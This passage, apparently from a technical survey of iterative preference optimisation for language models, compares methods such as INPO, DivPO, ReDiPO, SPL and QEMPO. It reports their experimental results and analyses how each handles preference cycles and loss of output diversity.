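This is a weighted harmonic mean, so the lowest probability has the most influence. If two equally weighted models assign probabilities of 20 and 0.2 per cent to an answer, the combined value is about 0.4 per cent. The policy therefore incurs a large penalty for answers to which any one reference model assigns a low probability.

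Different models can assign a long answer log-probabilities that differ by hundreds of nats. Le and colleagues therefore limit how far each extra reference model's log-probabilities can be from those of the policy's starting model. On a small preference dataset, a Llama 2 model with Mistral as its second reference ranked 61 per cent of test pairs correctly with a suitable limit and 45 per cent without one. Ordinary DPO ranked 54 per cent correctly.

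In a larger test, Mistral averaged 66.1 per cent on six benchmarks with three references, up from 65.0 per cent with DPO. Its GSM8K accuracy rose from 53.7 to 60.5 per cent, even though neither of the added references reached 24 per cent on its own. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come from the added references' mathematical skill, and may come from a different kind of regularisation.

The weights a_k depend on how strongly each reference separates the chosen answer from the rejected one, regardless of which it prefers, so a reference that is confidently wrong can gain influence. These experiments also trained offline for a fixed number of passes, so they did not test whether extra references prevent decline over rounds. Saved checkpoints from one run would be much more alike than Llama and Mistral. When the second reference was a fine-tuned relative of the first, training was stable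 without a limit, but the best setting improved on DPO by only two points.

### Replaying earlier answers

An older model can also influence the policy through the answers it wrote. *Llama 2* (2023) describes an early example from Meta's chat models. The latest model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned a new version on them. The third version learned only from the second version's samples. It improved overall but lost some skills, such as writing rhyming verse. For later versions, Meta added the best samples from all earlier rounds, which restored these skills, although it published no figures showing this.

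Each new version started from the base model, so the loss probably came from gaps in the latest samples rather than from accumulated damage to the weights. Restarting does not restore a skill that is missing from the new training data. Meta's later reinforcement-learning stage also used the original policy as a fixed reference and penalised distance from it. When Meta collected new human comparisons, it sampled answers from both the new and the previous model, partly to check for regressions.

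*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt, usually from the best checkpoint of the previous round or the best one for a particular capability. Training examples for a skill therefore did not have to come from a checkpoint that had lost it.

Fine-tuning on old answers directly raises their probability. Replaying old pairs through DPO gives weaker protection, because the DPO loss can fall while both answers become less likely. Replay can also reinforce the same preference repeatedly if the reference model is updated between rounds. If a developer replays a near-tie with a soft label of 0.55 in three rounds at β = 0.1 and updates the reference each time, the total margin grows from 2 nats to 6, which corresponds to a preference of 65 per cent instead of 55. Scoring replayed pairs against the original reference would avoid this.

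### Preferences without a single ranking

None of these anchors identifies a best answer when preferences form a cycle. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, instead seek a policy that no other policy can reliably beat. Their method, INPO, treats training as a game between two policies. The first policy tries to raise the following payoff, and the second tries to lower it:

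$$J(\pi_1,\pi_2)=P(\pi_1\succ\pi_2)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Each player is rewarded for winning comparisons and staying close to the first model, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. In this game, both players have the same equilibrium policy, the Nash policy. If the KL terms are negligible, it wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy. In the three-user cycle, if the first model gives A, B and C a third of the probability each, so does the Nash policy.

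INPO approaches this policy by comparing the current policy's answers with one another. If P(y ≻ π_t) is an answer's average win rate against them, the ideal update is:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t)\big)$$

INPO's update matches the IPO update in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, with fully on-policy samples and a permanent weight of ητ on the first model. INPO does not have to estimate the win rates, because its loss uses only the winner of each pair. This loss is the squared difference between η/2 and the policy's margin over the blended reference.

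The permanent weight τ can determine whether the last policy settles. In the three-user example with η = 5 and τ = 0, each round multiplies a small departure from the even split by 1.11, so the policy spirals outwards. With τ = 0.1, the factor is 0.69 and the policy returns to the even split.

#### Average policy or last policy

Zhang, Yu and colleagues prove guarantees for both the average policy and the last one. An equal mixture of the policies from all T rounds approaches the Nash policy, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The last policy approaches it too, but the proof requires a positive τ and an update strength η that falls over the rounds. Its bound is:

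$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_T)\;\le\;\frac{32\,C^2}{\tau^2\,(T+1)}, \qquad C\ge 1$$

The experiments used the last policy, but with a constant η of 200 and a τ of about 0.0017. At that τ, the bound takes more than 11 million rounds to fall below one nat, and the experiments ran for three. With such a large η, the ideal update would also oscillate in the three-user example. Real training stops far short of the ideal update, so the language models did not necessarily oscillate, but the theorem provides no useful guarantee about them.

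#### Results

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with new prompts in each round. The two judges were an ordinary reward model, whose scores cannot produce cyclic preferences, and a preference model, which can produce them because it compares two answers directly. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are win rates in per cent.

| Method | Judge | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
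|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8 | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

INPO beat iterative DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval even with the reward model as judge, so its advantage cannot come only from handling cyclic preferences. The different loss and the search for a good η may explain much of it. Removing the permanent pull towards the first model lowered the AlpacaEval score by 2.2 points with the reward model and 1.0 with the preference model, so this pull accounted for only a small part of INPO's lead over three rounds.

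The experiments also departed from the theory by training on the best and worst of eight answers instead of random pairs from the current policy. The published scores are for the final models, so they do not show whether performance dipped between rounds.

A Nash policy preserves variety only when preferences are balanced or the anchor is strong. Suppose A beats B 60 per cent of the time and the first model gives them equal probability. At equilibrium, A's log-probability exceeds B's by 0.1/τ nats, where τ is the strength of the anchor. At the τ used in these experiments, the gap is about 60 nats, and B practically disappears. Keeping B at 27 per cent would require a τ of 0.1, about 60 times as large.

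## Training objectives that protect diversity

The standard objective rewards a policy for good answers and penalises it for diverging from the reference model, but it does not reward variety. If two answers have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio between their probabilities. For example, if the reference model produces one 1,000 times as often as the other, so does the optimal policy.

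When one answer is more popular, the objective widens its lead even if the labels are accurate and the reference stays fixed. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider a population where 80 per cent prefer A to B. With β = 0.1 and a reference that treats both equally, the optimal policy raises the 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power and chooses A 99.9999 per cent of the time. They also imagine a survey on reducing income inequality, with four options that have 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent support. By the same formula, the most popular option would get 99.996 per cent of the policy's answers.

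A larger β would reduce this effect, but Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that it would also keep the policy close to a less well-trained model. Their method, DivPO, keeps the DPO loss and changes how the preference pairs are chosen.

### Choosing rare good answers

DivPO builds each pair as follows:

1. The policy writes a pool of answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
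2. A setting ρ defines two groups. Answers whose scores lie within a share ρ of the score range from the top can be chosen, and those within the same distance of the bottom can be rejected.
3. The rarest answer in the top group becomes the chosen one, and the most common answer in the bottom group becomes the rejected one.

A response can count as rare if it has a low probability under the policy, if its words seldom occur in the rest of the pool, or if a language model labels it rare. The table shows a made-up pool of settings for a short story.

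| Answer | Score | Probability under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| A lighthouse | 0.90 | 30% |
| An old library | 0.86 | 15% |
| A salt mine | 0.82 | 2% |
| An airport lounge | 0.60 | 5% |
| A dark forest | 0.30 | 20% |
| A haunted house | 0.18 | 18% |
| Somewhere nice | 0.10 | 1% |

The scores span 0.80, so with ρ = 0.2 the top group starts at 0.74 and the bottom group ends at 0.26. Ordinary best-against-worst selection would pair the lighthouse with "somewhere nice". Training on that pair makes the policy's most common answer even more common and suppresses an answer it almost never gives. DivPO pairs the salt mine with the haunted house. At ρ = 0, it would pick the same pair as the ordinary method. At ρ = 0.5, every answer belongs to one of the groups, and DivPO pairs the salt mine with the dark forest. The score gap within the pair shrinks from 0.80 at ρ = 0 to 0.64 at ρ = 0.2 and 0.52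 at ρ = 0.5, so the pairs provide less information about quality.

Lanchantin and colleagues first tested DivPO on a single prompt, which asks for a fictional person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. Llama 3.1 8B named more than a tenth of its characters Astrid. Answers in the valid format received a reward of 1 and all others 0, so DivPO paired rare valid answers with common valid ones. It also used some pairs of one valid and one invalid answer, the only kind of pair that DPO used. Diversity here is the number of different names, cities or jobs divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three.

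| Method | Diversity | Valid outputs | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| DPO, offline | 20.4% | 99.3% | 0.142 |
| DivPO, offline | 45.0% | 98.7% | 0.139 |
| DPO, online | 8.5% | 100.0% | 0.139 |
| DivPO, online | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

No DPO pair ranked one valid name above another, but online DPO severely reduced the variety of names. The comparison with the initial model somewhat exaggerates this loss, because that model produced fewer valid outputs and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats. The comparison between the two online methods does not have this problem.

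Quality suffered more in a test that asked for five keywords for a story. With ρ = 0.3, DivPO produced 75 per cent more unique words than DPO, but its win rate against the initial model was 67.7 per cent, compared with 83.5 per cent for DPO. With ρ = 0.1, DivPO's win rate was 84.1 per cent and the gain in unique words was about 10 per cent. The smaller gain is the better estimate of how much variety DivPO added on this task without lowering quality.

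The trade-off was more favourable on ordinary requests. The next table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 results after 500 updates, including the number of unique words across 32 answers to each prompt.

| Method | Unique words | Length-controlled win rate | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 1,393 | 23.6% | 2,643 |
| DPO | 995 | 41.3% | 1,915 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.1 | 1,181 | 42.7% | 1,978 |
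| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 1,327 | 41.7% | 1,985 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.4 | 1,455 | 42.3% | 2,138 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 1,910 | 31.3% | 3,878 |

At ρ = 0.4, DivPO restored the initial model's variety of words without a measurable loss of quality. Its one-point lead over DPO in win rate is too small to mean much, since the standard error of the raw win rate is about 1.5 points. At ρ = 0.5, quality dropped by ten points and answers doubled in length.

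Lanchantin and colleagues did not test DivPO over separate rounds. Their online runs come closest, generating fresh answers at every update for up to several hundred updates, but they used only one prompt. In that test, a name that became too common could be chosen as the rejected answer, which would push its probability back down. On ordinary prompts with ρ below 0.5, a common good answer cannot be rejected, so this correction is weaker.

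### When the pool has no variety left

DivPO can only choose from answers that the policy still generates. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, asked Qwen3 4B ten times to invent a monster for a game set underground. Every answer was a translucent child-spirit with a name such as Hollow Echo or Glimmerwraith. If all the candidates are this similar, choosing even the rarest one adds little diversity.

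Their alternative, ReDiPO, also samples from the base model, the version before any post-training. The chat model rewrites the base model's answers in its own style, and filters remove unsafe or poor ones. ReDiPO then pairs answers with similar quality scores. In each pair, the chosen answer is the one that differs more from its nearest neighbour in the pool. The table shows how many of ten answers were meaningfully different, then the MT-Bench score.

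| Model | Before training | DivPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.56 / 7.45 | 2.57 / 7.28 | 6.00 / 7.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.57 / 6.92 | 5.23 / 7.06 | 7.43 / 6.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.16 / 6.48 | 4.97 / 6.08 | 7.42 / 6.59 |

In another team's tests, DivPO did not change diversity by more than the margin of error, and it lowered Llama's accuracy on IFEval from 74.3 to 60.4 per cent. ReDiPO lowered it to 68.4 per cent. The team used its own version of DivPO, which trained only a small set of added weights, so these results don't refute the original ones, but they do show that the benefit depends on the set-up.

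The experiment also doesn't prove that the missing base-model answers were the cause. On OLMo, ReDiPO with randomly selected pairs scored only 5.76, so the base model's answers were not enough without the selection rule. A run with the same rule and only the chat model's answers would have shown whether the rule was enough without the base model's answers. ReDiPO, too, had only one offline round.

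### Separating the two parts of the KL penalty

Slocum and colleagues change the objective instead of the pairs. The KL penalty is the difference between two quantities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-H(\pi)$$

H(π) is the policy's entropy. The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is high when the policy writes answers that the reference model finds unlikely. In the standard objective, β sets the weight of both. Soft Preference Learning (SPL) gives the entropy its own weight α:

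$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \pi^*\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\beta/\alpha}\,\exp(r/\alpha)$$

When α = β, this is the standard objective. If the reference policy assigns A and B equal probability, the optimal policy's odds of A over B are the population's odds raised to the power 1/α. The table shows A's probability with β = 0.1.

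| Entropy weight α | α/β | 80% prefer A | 55% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard) | 1 | 99.9999% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 99.9% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 94% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 80% | 55% |

At α = 1, the policy reproduces the population's preferences exactly. Doubling the standard entropy weight helps when preferences are nearly tied but has little effect when there is a clear majority.

The ratio α/β works like a sampling temperature for whole answers, whereas ordinary temperature flattens each next-token choice separately. If ordinary temperature raises the chance of a nonsensical token to 1 per cent at each step, 87 per cent of 200-token answers will contain at least one. Flattening the distribution over whole answers preserves their ranking by probability, so the most preferred answer remains the most likely.

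SPL can be trained on pairs with a loss much like DPO's:

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi(y^-\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

SPL could make answers longer unless something else limits their length, because it does the opposite of AIPO's correction. In the earlier AIPO example, the short answer's log-probability is 40 nats higher than the long one's. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, SPL scales the first update by 0.02 if the judge chose the short answer and by 0.98 if it chose the long one, while DPO scales it by 0.5 in either case.

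In the main experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model on dialogue preferences and varied α/β from 1 to 11. They compared SPL with DPO at different sampling temperatures, pairing each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. SPL gave the better trade-off between quality and diversity in all nine comparisons, and in six it also beat DPO with three sampling methods that exclude unlikely tokens. Quality still fell as α grew, but SPL's output never became mostly nonsense.

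A second experiment tested how SPL affects accuracy in mathematics. DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and SPL was less accurate when the model had only one try. On the hardest GSM8K problems, SPL's accuracy with 128 tries was 10 per cent higher than DPO's and 4 per cent higher than that of DPO with a raised temperature. SPL needed 84 tries to match DPO's result with 128. SPL is therefore better suited to users who can check many answers than to those who read only the first.

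All of these models had a single offline training run. In theory, SPL should also limit concentration over repeated rounds. If each round uses the latest policy as the reference and the rewards stay fixed, the log-odds between two answers with a reward gap of Δr settle at Δr/(α − β), whereas they grow without limit under the standard objective. But with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a reward gap that implies an 80 per cent preference for one answer over the other still gives the policy a 99.9999 per cent preference after many rounds. Raising α to 1 lowers this to 82 per cent.

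### Maximising entropy at a fixed quality

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, reverse the roles of reward and entropy. Their method, QEMPO, looks for the policy with the highest entropy among those whose average reward is at least as high as the standard method's. The solution and the loss for preference pairs are:

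$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\exp\big(\lambda\,r(x,y)\big), \qquad L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac1\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

QEMPO gives equal probability to answers with equal rewards, regardless of how likely they were under the reference model. A variant, QEMPO-KL, also limits the KL divergence from the reference model.

QEMPO's pairwise loss has the same form as SPL's, although Pan and colleagues describe the objectives as distinct. QEMPO is SPL with β = 0 and α = 1/λ. At the experimental settings, QEMPO-KL is SPL with α = 0.014 and β = 0.01. For offline training, the researchers fix λ in advance instead of solving for the value that meets the quality constraint, and they never check the constraint during training.

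The policy that fully optimises the QEMPO objective would be a poor language model. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 to the power 1,000 possible texts of 200 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. At the λ of 250 used here, a reward lead of 1 makes a good answer only about 10 to the power 109 times as likely as a bad one, which is too little to offset the number of gibberish texts, so the policy would mostly produce gibberish. Starting from a good chat model and stopping training long before the optimum probably prevents this in practice.

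The offline experiments used one pass over UltraFeedback. The table shows average diversity of wording, meaning and syntax, followed by the MT-Bench score. The baseline, which the paper calls RLHF, follows a DPO recipe.

| Model | Before training | Baseline | SPL | QEMPO | QEMPO-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 41.3 / 6.00 | 40.4 / 6.30 | 42.7 / 6.29 | 42.9 / 6.54 | 42.5 / 6.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.3 / 5.32 | 41.8 / 5.68 | 43.6 / 5.15 | 43.8 / 5.82 | 44.1 / 5.55 |
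| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.3 / 7.78 | 37.0 / 7.90 | 40.8 / 7.82 | 38.7 / 7.92 | 38.3 / 7.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 / 7.67 | 38.0 / 7.80 | 37.2 / 6.71 | 39.2 / 7.84 | 39.7 / 7.31 |

QEMPO slightly beat the baseline on both measures with all four models. QEMPO-KL lost half a point of quality on the larger Llama. SPL did badly on that model but produced the most diverse outputs on the larger Qwen. Pan and colleagues attribute SPL's instability to its separate entropy and cross-entropy terms, but QEMPO-KL has the same terms, so different settings are a more likely cause.

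The theory also explains less of QEMPO's success than the paper suggests. Under one theorem, plain QEMPO has higher entropy than QEMPO-KL, but at the other settings used, the theorem requires λ to be about 71 or less. With λ at 250, the ideal policy would separate near-ties more sharply than the baseline's ideal policy would. The measured gains must therefore come from how a short training run behaves.

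Pan and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model online on mathematics, with ten fresh answers per problem and three passes over the data. At first, entropy rose too far and the reward dropped sharply, because the policy could lower its loss by making wrong answers more varied. Restricting the entropy term to correct answers stabilised training. Pass@1 was about the same as with the baseline, but QEMPO outperformed the baseline as the number of tries grew, especially on harder problems. This remedy needs an answer key or a judge that can identify when variety is harmless. Neither experiment used separate preference rounds.

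### How large an exploration bonus must be

With SPL and QEMPO, developers have to find the right entropy weight by trial and error. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong an entropy term has to be in a different kind of training. Their model samples several answers to a question and is rewarded for answers that match the majority. This training uses no outside judge or preference pairs, so the results apply only indirectly to iterative preference optimisation, where the closest parallel is a self-rewarding loop.

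In the simplest case, a question has n possible answers, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and an exploration term of strength c pulls the policy towards an even split. Two thresholds separate three outcomes:

$$c_{\text{low}}=\frac1n, \qquad c_{\text{high}}=\frac{n}{4(n-1)}$$

With ten answers, the two thresholds for c are 0.10 and 0.28. Below 0.10, the policy almost always settles on the answer that was most probable at the start. Above 0.28, it always returns to equal probabilities. Between the thresholds, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities. Suppose c is 0.2 and the nine answers other than the leading one share the remaining probability equally. The leading answer then falls back to 10 per cent if it starts below 23.5 per cent, and climbs to 76.5 per cent if it starts above that.

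Escaping collapse can take more exploration than preventing it because a common answer agrees with more of the other samples, so it earns a higher reward and becomes more common still. Early on, its lead is small enough that weak exploration can cancel it. Once the answer holds half the probability, only a value of c above the upper threshold will dislodge it.

In theory, a fixed outside judge does not create this trap. Its rewards do not rise with an answer's popularity, so SPL's objective has the same optimum from every starting point. In practice, a collapsed policy may never sample the alternatives that the judge would reward.

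Hwang and Hwang also analyse a bonus for rare answers, equal to a coefficient times −log of the answer's share of the group. Near collapse, most groups of G samples contain only one answer, so they have no effect on training, and the others usually have just one sample with a different answer. That sample misses the majority reward of 1 but gets a larger bonus, and its total reward is higher than the others' if the coefficient exceeds 1/log(G − 1), or 0.51 for eight samples. However, GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which is small near collapse. If the bonus is added after this division, the division magnifies the majority reward but not the bonus. For eight samples, the coefficient must then be about 1.4 to prevent collapse and 1.6 to undo it. For 64 samples, the values are 0.57 and 1.95.

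The researchers tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options. Because each answer is a single letter, they could calculate its probability exactly. In all four runs where they slowly raised the exploration term on a collapsed model, the model escaped collapse at or just after the predicted value of 0.243 (the upper threshold adjusted for groups of 16). With the rare-answer bonus, every run that started with varied answers collapsed at 0.8 times the predicted threshold, and none did at about 1.2 times.

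They then trained the related Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 200 updates on 128 competition problems with free-form answers, drawing eight samples per problem. They chose the problems so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them.

| | Before training | No bonus | Bonus of 0.6, added before the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems collapsed onto one answer | – | 66–79% | 0–2% |
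| pass@1 | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| pass@32 | – | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy when a separate model picks from 32 | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

Adding the same bonus after the division failed to prevent collapse in 62 to 77 per cent of problems. Adding it before the division prevented collapse but eliminated nearly all of the gain in pass@1. The bonus also could not correct a wrong majority, because it treats all answers alike and so leaves their order unchanged. When a separate model picked the best of 32 solutions, the untrained model still did better than either trained one.
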